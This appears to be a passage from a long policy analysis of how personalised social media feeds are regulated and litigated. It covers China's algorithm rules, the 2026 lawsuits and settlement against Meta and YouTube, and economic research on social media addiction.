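| Content of the feed | No material that could lead minors to copy unsafe conduct (Article 18) | Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6) |
| Labels | Users can choose or delete them (Article 17) | No labels based on unlawful or "harmful" information (Article 10) |
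| Trending lists and front pages | No fake likes or manipulated rankings (Article 14) | Display material that fits mainstream values (Article 11) |
| Disclosure | Explain the basic workings to users (Article 16) | Register influential algorithms and give inspectors technical help and data (Articles 24 and 28) |

"Positive energy" is an official phrase for uplifting material that suits the Communist Party's message. Article 13 also requires platforms to carry news only from outlets within a scope set by the state.

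The rules' protections for users are sometimes hard to separate from their controls on information. Article 14 protects users from rigged rankings, but it does so by forbidding platforms to control trending topics in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Article 11 requires platforms to intervene manually and promote approved material in the same lists. A platform may therefore break the law either by promoting a topic for its own reasons or by failing to promote an approved one.

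At a forum the CAC organised in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that news organisations can tag their posts with labels such as "refuting rumours", "official response" or "thematic publicity", and that Weibo gives tagged original posts more weight in its recommendations. He said Weibo also gives extra traffic to "positive energy" topics, and that 96 per cent of its trending topics on social and current affairs in 2024 came from the media. Li, Lei and Zhou cover the forum in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*.

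### How limits on companies can strengthen the state

South China Morning Post's *China’s algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech’s sway* presents the Provisions as part of an effort to reduce technology companies' influence over public opinion. Someone else may gain the influence a company loses. This can be illustrated with the simplified score from the discussion of California's law, which adds a general rating of the post to a prediction for the individual user. Suppose the company gives official news a higher general rating to satisfy Article 6. The predictions for the first two clips below come from the earlier example, and the other numbers are invented.

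| Clip | General rating | Predicted reaction | Score with personalisation | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Official news | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Turning off personalisation moves the crash clip from first place to last, as the cooking enthusiast wanted, but it also moves the official news from last to first. With personalisation on, the news would have needed a general rating above 2.5 to reach the top of her feed, whereas now it needs only a rating above 0.1. It also comes first for everyone else who has turned personalisation off. Ranking by her own habits had limited the effect of the government's preferences on her feed.

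A shared list is also easier to supervise. An official can open Weibo's trending page and see whether gossip has displaced approved topics, but would need far more data to check hundreds of millions of personal feeds. The penalties of September 2025 concerned trending lists, which fits this explanation.

Turning off personalisation may change how much official material users see, depending on what replaces the personalised feed. A newest-first list of posts from followed accounts has no general rating for the government to adjust, so to influence it the government would have to remove posts or pressure the people who write them. Article 17 does not require platforms to offer such a list. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how much official material Douyin users see with personalisation on and off.

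Enforcement gives the state a second source of influence. To check that a switch works or that a model does not encourage addiction, a regulator needs access to the company's systems. With that access, it can also ask why a patriotic video ranked low. The campaign against information cocoons also gave the state influence over content, because a rule against repetitive feeds requires someone to decide what people should see instead. According to *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* (Li, 2024), the campaign was meant to make companies promote "healthy content".

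Repealing Article 17, which requires the off switch, would leave the government with nearly all its power over online content, because China controlled that content long before 2022 and Article 6 applies to personalised feeds too. A country could adopt Article 17 without Article 6, and the laws in New York and California leave the general rating to the company.

The concern is stronger for rules about results, such as a duty to make feeds diverse or high-quality, because a regulator cannot enforce them without judging what people watch. The EU's proposed limit on repeated exposure to harmful themes is such a rule, although a company there can challenge the regulator's judgment before an independent court. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by listing the harmful themes in the law itself, and by letting inspectors stop a platform from recommending something too often but not dictate what it recommends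 instead.

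## Lawsuits that treat feeds as defective products

In the United States, people who say a feed harmed them can sue the company under existing negligence law. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming one young woman, and a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million to reduce harm to children. Meta also settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion. These cases challenged personalised ranking, among other features, but neither the New Mexico order nor the settlement bans it. The settlement requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed as an alternative.

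### Negligent design and failure to warn

To win a negligence claim, a person has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and injured her as a result. In a design case, the failure is choosing a design that a careful company would have avoided, usually because a safer one was available. In a failure-to-warn case, the company knew of a danger that users would not have recognised and did not tell them. Courts developed these rules largely for physical goods such as cars and power tools. A user suing an app company might base a design claim on videos that keep playing at 2 a.m., and a warning claim on an allegation that the company hid its own research on lost sleep.

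States can also sue, usually under consumer protection law or public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. New Mexico used both, as did Massachusetts, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The states make much the same complaint about design as plaintiffs in product liability cases, though their claims are not strictly product liability claims.

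### Why the claims target design

New Mexico based its case against Meta on how the company designs and maintains its products. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state chose not to sue Meta as a publisher because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would have protected the company.

Many courts use a three-part test to decide whether Section 230 protects a company. The company must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have supplied the material. Most disputes are about the second part, which depends on the source of the duty the company allegedly broke.

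Suppose a 13-year-old watches crash clips until 3 a.m. and his parents sue the company that runs the app. A claim that the company should have removed the clips fails because it treats the company as a publisher. A claim that the app should have stopped playing videos at midnight may survive, because the company could have done that without judging any of the clips. A claim that the recommender should not have chosen so many crash clips is harder to classify, because the company's software made the choice, but publishers also choose what to show.

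Companies can correctly answer that no design does harm without content, since an endless feed of blank posts would not keep users awake. But a company can still have a duty that concerns only its design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the plaintiffs claimed that the filter and the app's rewards encouraged dangerous behaviour. The companies' answer is stronger for ranking than for autoplay, because ranking only chooses among posts.

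Courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits over their recommendation algorithms. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York treated the algorithms as part of publishing, so Section 230 protected the company. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "blackout challenge" video to her. Another appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not protect. In 2025, the Nevada Supreme Court let a claim about addictive features go ahead because the claim arose from a duty to provide a reasonably safe app.

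The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, found no binding precedent and relied on *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and the Nevada case. All three went against the company, but for different reasons. The *Anderson* court treated a recommendation as the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment might protect, while the other two courts treated the claims as being about product design. *Anderson* is also hard to reconcile with Davila's ruling in California that a personalised feed probably expresses nothing.

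Deception claims are safer for the states because they concern what the company itself said. In the states' federal case, the judge dismissed some claims but found that an alleged campaign to mislead the public about addiction fitted readily within many states' laws, according to the order published by FindLaw.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million. Hers was a bellwether case, a test case that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth. If a thousand other claimants each won the same amount, the companies would owe them $6 billion.

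In June the companies asked for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube had also appealed by the 15th (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

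Lawsuits over addictive design have mainly targeted autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations. The $6 million verdict was a single sum for one person's injury and did not separate how much each feature contributed. A company that wanted to avoid the next verdict could not tell from it whether to change its ranking, its notifications or both.

### The evidence in New Mexico

In the New Mexico case, a jury trial in Santa Fe from 2 February to 24 March 2026 dealt with what Meta had told the public. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In May, Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. He ruled on 6 August that they were.

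Much of the internal evidence in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court concerned features other than ranking. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates were "addictive-like". A 2020 slide used arrows to show fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. In a 2022 presentation on late-night use, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

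The state's evidence on ranking included a June 2023 presentation in which Meta's staff wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan, the computer scientist who had analysed Twitter's formula, testified that Meta predicts from moment to moment what each user is most likely to engage with. He said the company could instead ask users more often what they value, measure value over longer periods and rely less on implicit signals. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could present such changes as the safer design that the company should have chosen. They are also close to what the European Commission wants from TikTok.

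The most specific evidence against a recommender was about the accounts it suggested. In internal tests in 2019, teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to users it classed as groomers. In 2020 an employee wrote that People You May Know, which suggests accounts, was responsible for 80 per cent of "violating adult/minor connections". The laws in New York and California define an addictive feed by the media it presents, so they probably do not cover suggested accounts. Meta could stop suggesting children to adults without changing how it ranks posts.

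Three of Meta's expert witnesses said that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems, and a fourth criticised the state's statistics. According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video deposition that people use "addictive" colloquially and that the term does not describe how the products work. Biedscheid thought the experts' approach was too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole.

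The judge found that Meta's engagement features harm teenagers, but he did not estimate how much of the harm comes from ranking. He could not have done so from the state's figures, which concern exposure to social media as a whole. When he explained why harm was highly probable, he singled out features that "quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours of the day", which describes like counts and notifications better than it describes a recommender. The judgment is therefore stronger evidence against the apps' design as a whole than against personalised ranking.

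### A factory and its pollution

During the second trial, Meta compared itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and clean up, but may not close the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the analogy and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

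The $567 million goes into a fund, with $420 million for treatment and most of the rest for screening and prevention. The state wanted a 15-year plan, but the judge thought this would include harm that does not yet exist. The final plan lasts five years, according to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*. The judge also ordered changes to the apps, including warnings and a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18.

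The New Mexico judge did not restrict Meta's use of autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports his reasoning that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm the company. The public radio station KANW (2026) reports that he also repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order such changes. This looks inconsistent with his ruling that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claim. A possible explanation is that an order to change its algorithm would limit how a company arranges its posts in a way that paying for harm would not.

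The result disappointed Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, who told reporters that the features the order left alone have played a very important role in problematic use. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta has said it will appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, with four states seeking roughly $200 billion. The parties filed a settlement on 26 August, during the trial's second week, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it. The settlement resolves the claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement, and the two agreements could cost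 Meta about $18 billion in total, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes the main terms, which last ten years.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $567 million, plus $375 million in penalties | Up to $17.1 billion |
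| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden from teenagers unless a supervising parent decides otherwise |
| Night and school hours | Not among the main changes reported | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default; no push notifications in school hours unless a parent changes this |
| Personalised feed | Unchanged | Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed without personalisation |

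The settlement allows 60 hours over a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's order. Its only provision for the feed itself is an off switch, which will have little effect if as few people use it as use TikTok's word filter.

Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pay a similar amount into the fund. The conditions do not include a chronological feed, so the states would not receive any more of Meta's money if rivals offered one, even though the companies compete directly on personalised ranking.

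An independent auditor will report on Meta's compliance and may take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, welcomes the time limits but wants outside scrutiny of the systems that identify which users are children. Connecticut's attorney general called the settlement "a floor, not a ceiling" because a new state law goes further in some respects and requires parental consent before minors receive addictive algorithms (Greenwich Free Press, *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta*).

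### Proving what caused one person's illness

A state suing over a public nuisance has to show harm to the community, while an individual claimant must prove that the product harmed her. In New Mexico, the health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that 21 per cent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Even if accurate, the estimate does not identify those children. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a 21 per cent probability would not be enough on its own to prove an individual's case.

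A standard formula converts a difference in risk into the chance that an exposure caused a particular case:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If the heavier use caused the whole difference, RR is 1.36 and the probability is 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26 per cent. The probability exceeds 50 per cent only when the risk more than doubles. The true figure could be lower, because depressed teenagers may use social media more, or higher, because lighter users also had some exposure.

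A claimant's case is stronger if she was well before she joined the app, slept badly as her use grew and recovered when she stopped. She also does not have to exclude other causes. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need only be a significant link to the injury. But to blame the ranking, she has to compare her illness with the one she would have had on the same app with a different feed. If she would have spent nearly as long scrolling through her friends' posts in chronological order, the design of the recommender made little difference.

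### Liability compared with a statutory limit

New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires none of this proof, because a platform can break the law whether or not a child becomes ill. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means the law applies to feeds that do a particular child no harm.

Under a statute, companies also know the rule in advance. California's platforms know that the ban for under-16s starts on 1 January 2027. But a jury decides years after the company built the feature, and another jury may reach the opposite conclusion about the same feature. Meta had some warning, since its staff had identified addictive-like features by 2018, but a small company without such research would have less.

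Legislators debate limits in public and answer to voters, whereas twelve jurors decide a single claim and lawyers negotiate settlements in private. Critics quoted by Calvert call Meta's multistate settlement "regulatory capture via litigation" and say it contains terms that a legislature could never impose. For example, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's law against showing like counts to minors, but Meta has now agreed to hide them. Because Meta consented, the settlement largely avoids the constitutional problem. The New Mexico judge ordered the same change without Meta's consent, so Meta could raise the First Amendment on appeal.

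In theory, liability has an advantage for adults because companies owe reasonable care to users of any age. But the 2026 cases all concerned harm to minors and relied partly on evidence that teenagers' brains are still developing. An adult could not use that argument, and the company could say that she knew what she was doing. Lawsuits can also compensate the people who were hurt, whereas California's AB 1709 does not let families seek compensation.

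## Whether behavioural feeds should be regulated like addictive products

Many people spend more time on social media than they want to, and after cutting down for a few weeks they tend to keep using it less. Economists treat these two patterns together as signs of an addictive product. Three economists estimated from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. This is a good reason to give people better tools for limiting their use, but a weaker reason to restrict personalised ranking, because the economists measured time spent in whole apps, not what the feeds showed. Psychiatrists have not agreed on a diagnosis of social media addiction, but consumer law does not require one.

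### The Digital Addiction experiment

In economics, an addictive product combines habit formation with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using the product now makes people want more of it later. Self-control problems mean that people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured the two separately.

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final sample were aged 18 to 64 and had Android phones. They installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

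To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39 per cent reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal at once. The researchers acknowledge that the habit could work in several ways. For example, online friendships may fade with neglect, leaving people less reason to return.

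To measure self-control, researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Depending on the version of the tool, people who reached their limit could extend it at once, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent still had limits strict enough to affect their use in the last weeks of the experiment. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

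The surveys helped participants set limits that matched the time they ideally wanted to spend. The researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without that help.

### How 22 minutes became 31 per cent

The experiment did not observe the 31 per cent directly. The researchers calculated it with a model that combines the two treatments, in three main steps:

1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If demand follows a straight line, each dollar changes use by about 22 minutes.
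2. In its first three weeks, the limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. Temptation therefore has the same effect as paying people about $1.09 an hour to use the apps.
3. Habit enlarges this effect. An extra minute a day now leads to an extra 0.34 minutes a day in the next three-week period, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total over all later periods. If R is the long-run reduction from removing temptation, then R = 24.3 + 0.49R, which gives about 48 minutes a day.

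Forty-eight minutes is 31 per cent of 153.

The second step assumes that the tool removed all temptation. If people still gave in sometimes, for instance by extending their limits, the true figure would be higher, and most alternative versions of the model gave larger estimates. The third step is less secure. It implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits wore off, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits and to money. A cautious legislator could rely on the 16 per cent observed in the experiment and treat 31 per cent as a plausible long-run estimate.

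Individuals also differ widely from the average. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They caution that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and that the participants were adults with an average age of 34. Young people may form habits more easily and notice their own self-control problems less.

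Cutting down had modest benefits. People in the bonus group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The reductions lasted only a few weeks, so larger effects over a longer period remain possible.

### Rising engagement and falling welfare

A feed could cause overuse even if the company behind it only wanted to please its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

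In their model, a user has impulses, which respond to the item on the screen, and considered preferences, which take account of what else she could do with her time. After each item, there is a probability q that she still gets something out of the session by her considered preferences. While she does, each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes is worth W. Once she has had enough, she may still carry on by impulse. The probability that an item draws her into the next one is p, which the researchers call "moreishness". If she uses the app at all, the averages for a session are:

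Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough.

Suppose the cooking enthusiast from the earlier example wants to watch ten videos in an evening (q = 0.9). Each is worth 2 to her and takes time worth 1. The platform then changes the mix so that the videos give her a stronger urge to keep watching but are no more valuable.

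| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would average 21.5 videos and leave her worse off by 1.5, so she stops opening the app. The company sees her engagement nearly double before she leaves without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

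Suppose the platform finds better recipes instead, so that she wants 20 videos (q = 0.95) and p stays at 0. She watches 20 and her net benefit is 20. She is far better off than in the first case, but the platform's logs would show 19 videos a session in that case and 20 in this one, so engagement ranking cannot distinguish the two by session length. The researchers suggest surveys that ask people whether they were happy with a session or how long they had wanted to stay.

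They also conclude that the effect of a feature such as autoplay depends on the content it plays. A ban on autoplay would therefore help more on some feeds than on others.

The model shows that engagement can rise while welfare falls, but not how often this happens. It leaves out habit formation and assumes that users can judge in advance whether a session will be worth it. Participants in the 2020 experiment slightly underestimated their future use, so real users might keep coming back for longer than the model predicts. The model also treats considered preferences as the real ones. Someone who planned to study but spent a happy evening watching comedy might not agree that her plan better reflected what she wanted.

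### The dispute over diagnosis

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists problematic social media use as a disorder, according to *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 recognises gambling disorder as an addiction and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises both gambling and gaming disorders and has a residual category for other addictive behaviours. Potenza (2025) suggests in *Online Behavioral Addictions* that problematic social media use may belong in that category. *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* mentions the same proposal but cautions that evidence about the specific features of such a disorder is still too limited.

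Part of the dispute is about method, because researchers have often adapted the criteria for drug addiction to other kinds of behaviour. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* criticises this approach and rejects two of the borrowed criteria, salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts) and tolerance (she needs more and more of it). A student who has just moved abroad might meet both because she misses her friends. Without agreed criteria, estimates of how many people have a problem range from 3.5 to 25 per cent, according to *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*.

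People also feel addicted more often than they show symptoms of addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports a survey of 380 American Instagram users by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Eighteen per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. The 2 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents about eight people, and it may not apply to teenagers because the average age was 44. In the 2020 experiment, 41 per cent of participants often or always had at least one experience associated with more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down. This is far above 2 per cent partly because one such experience is much more common than the cluster of symptoms that clinicians look for.

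Anderson and Wood then studied a second group of 824 users and prompted some of them to think of their use as an addiction. These people felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. If the effect is general, laws that label feeds "addictive" might discourage some users from trying to cut down, although nobody seems to have tested whether a law's wording does this.

The evidence on adolescents is more worrying. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of 10. They measured screen time and used questionnaires to assess addictive use. Nearly a third of the children reported increasingly addictive use of social media or mobile phones from the age of 11. Children whose social media use became increasingly addictive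 had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of children whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with suicidal or mental health outcomes.

By the formula in the discussion of lawsuits, a risk ratio of 2.14 gives a 53 per cent probability that addictive use caused a particular case. This holds only if the link is entirely causal, which this study cannot establish. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, J. John Mann, who co-wrote the study, wants controlled trials of treatments and says it is not known whether children need to give up screens or only restrict them. He adds that in other addictions, partial access can quickly reinforce the problem.

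*Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study suggesting that frequent social media users with symptoms such as depression or anxiety may feel better if they use their phones less.

Also in November 2026, a report in The Lancet Psychiatry called problematic internet use a global threat to public health that affects more than 10 per cent of people, according to 1070 WDIA's *Experts Warn Doomscrolling Is A Growing Global Health Threat* (2026). Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026) reports that experts called for stricter regulation of platforms and warned about features designed to keep people online. The 10 per cent is not the share of people addicted to feeds, because problematic internet use also includes pornography, online shopping and "cyberchondria", or compulsive searching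 about illness, according to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026).

### Regulating without a diagnosis

ITIF uses the lack of a diagnosis to attack the Digital Fairness Act. Patrick Grady, who heads its work on European technology policy, says the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, because none exists. In his view, the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. He argues that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

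The lack of a diagnosis is not a strong objection to a consumer law. Allcott and colleagues point out that concerns about self-control have also led governments to regulate consumer credit and sugary drinks. Borrowers don't need a diagnosis to benefit from lending rules, and the Digital Fairness Act would likewise give every adult an off switch, whether or not they have a disorder. Halsall (2026) argues for precautionary changes to technology companies' business practices and objects to leaving children and their families responsible for reducing the harm.

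Grady's question about books is harder to answer, since a law has to distinguish addictive features from absorbing ones. Under the test proposed in the 2026 brief, a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. In the example above, the more moreish mix is addictive and the better recipes are engaging, although both lengthen the session by about the same amount.

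Participants in the 2020 experiment made such distinctions. On average, they wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22 per cent, use email, news and maps as much as before, and listen to slightly more music and podcasts. The test would therefore not cover some popular media. But participants also wanted to spend less time on video streaming, so Grady could answer that the test does cover a modern form of television. That need not be a flaw, since the Digital Fairness Act also applies to streaming services, and a viewer may want to watch a series without wanting autoplay.

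Grady's criticism is stronger when he warns of arbitrary enforcement. The Act refers to compulsive use without specifying how companies should measure it. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by asking companies to test whether users would choose a feature in advance.

### The comparison with tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Lawyers for families suing social media companies in Los Angeles have compared the platforms to cigarettes, according to Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*. Tobacco is a poor match in several respects, and the best comparison depends on which regulatory tool a government wants to adopt.

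Tobacco exposure is easy to count in cigarettes, and the danger rises with the number smoked, but hours on a screen are a much cruder measure. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* describes the links between screen time and adolescents' mental health as often weak to modest, and notes that screen time includes activities as different as gaming, chatting and reading. Donadoni, Marazziti and Mucci write in *Algorithmic entrapment the silent erosion of user autonomy and mental health* that, in large groups of adolescents, 10 to 15 per cent of users account for most of the association between use and distress. Alcohol is a closer comparison, because many people drink moderately and heavy drinkers suffer much of the harm. If the harm from feeds is similarly concentrated, a single time limit for all adults would restrict many people who have no problem.

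A health warning like the one on a cigarette packet is also hard to justify, since it needs a claim about harm that applies to most readers. A warning that feeds are habit-forming would be easier to defend but might change little, because participants in the 2020 experiment understood the habit and did not act on that knowledge. They predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep their use down after it ended, and they underestimated their own future use by only about 4 per cent. But those who knew that the bonus would start in three weeks hardly cut down beforehand, even though this would have made the money easier to earn.

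Governments tax tobacco and alcohol partly to discourage use. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a tax of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level that participants would have chosen in advance. At that level, about 105 minutes a day, the average participant would pay around $700 a year. People with good self-control would also pay, and the tax would be the same for an hour of recipes as for an hour of crash clips. It is therefore a poor way to discourage one method of ranking.

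People get far more from social media than most smokers get from cigarettes. The 2026 brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20.3 billion a year across all American users, and cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond anything they pay. These figures are a strong argument against banning platforms for adults, but they do not settle whether to ban personalised feeds, because the benefit estimates also cover messages from friends and everything else a platform offers.

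Personalised feeds also have an unusually close substitute, closer than nicotine patches are to cigarettes, because a user who gives up behavioural ranking can stay on the same app with the same friends and videos. This supports design standards, which change a product without removing it, much as a gambling regulator might slow down a slot machine. But a standard for only a few apps could send people to others. In the experiment, about half of the time that the limit tool saved on the six target apps moved to other apps on the phone. The bonus, which covered all six at once, had no detectable effect on the use of other apps. The difference could have other causes, but it is a reason to apply a standard to every app with a similar feed.

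Smoking and drinking harm other people through second-hand smoke and drunk driving, and social media can harm non-users by leaving them out. The 2026 brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues which found that users valued a platform, but that its overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Someone may stay on a platform only because her friends are there, even if they would all prefer that it did not exist.

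This kind of harm supports rules that apply to a whole group, such as age limits. The American campaign Wait Until 8th applies the same idea without a law: parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed. But the pressure comes mainly from friends' presence on a platform, so it is a stronger argument for an age limit on accounts than for a ban on behavioural ranking. A feed of strangers' videos may create less of this pressure than a network of classmates.

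The best argument for regulating feeds more strictly than tobacco is that a recommender adapts to each person. A cigarette company sells the same cigarette to millions of people, whereas a feed can learn that one user stops for car crashes and another for dieting videos. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a host who could engineer each crisp to make a guest eat as many as possible. Gambling apps are a closer comparison to feeds than cigarettes are, because companies continually test and refine them as people play. This comparison supports limits on the signals a feed may use, such as the EU's proposed default for minors. But tailoring can help a person find a rare hobby or avoid distressing videos, and nicotine has no comparable use. A standard that rewards user satisfaction, measured by surveys, would preserve more of that benefit than a ban on personalisation.

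Self-exclusion from gambling is also the most useful model for adults. In many places, a gambler can ask a casino to refuse her entry, and she cannot reverse that request at the door. The limit tool worked similarly. Only about 5 per cent of the people who completed the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, but 89 per cent of those offered the tool set limits that would have reduced their use. Allcott and colleagues note that most built-in tools, including Apple's, let users override a limit immediately. They suggest that even a short delay could help, because temptation may pass quickly. If the delay is too long, people may abandon the tool.

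An off switch for personalisation could let users choose to wait a day before they can turn personalisation back on. The Integrity Institute's *Recommendation*, a list of possible interventions, includes an opt-out from proactive recommendations for adults, time limits that users set for themselves, and regular resets of the profile behind a feed. All three leave more choice to adults than a ban would.

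Self-exclusion is less suitable for teenagers, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them and may see little reason to restrict themselves. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling laws all set minimum ages for similar reasons. But the 2020 experiment included nobody under 18, so the case for an age limit must rest on research into adolescents. The 2026 brief says it is unclear whether no use at all is better for young people than unregulated use. An age limit on particular features, as in New York and California, is easier to defend on this evidence than a ban on accounts.

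### Separating personalisation from scrolling and notifications

None of this research shows how much overuse comes from behavioural ranking. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what the user was looking at. Web browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes, and much of browser use involves no feed. Both the bonus and the limits reduced use of entire apps, including messages, search and notifications as well as recommendations.

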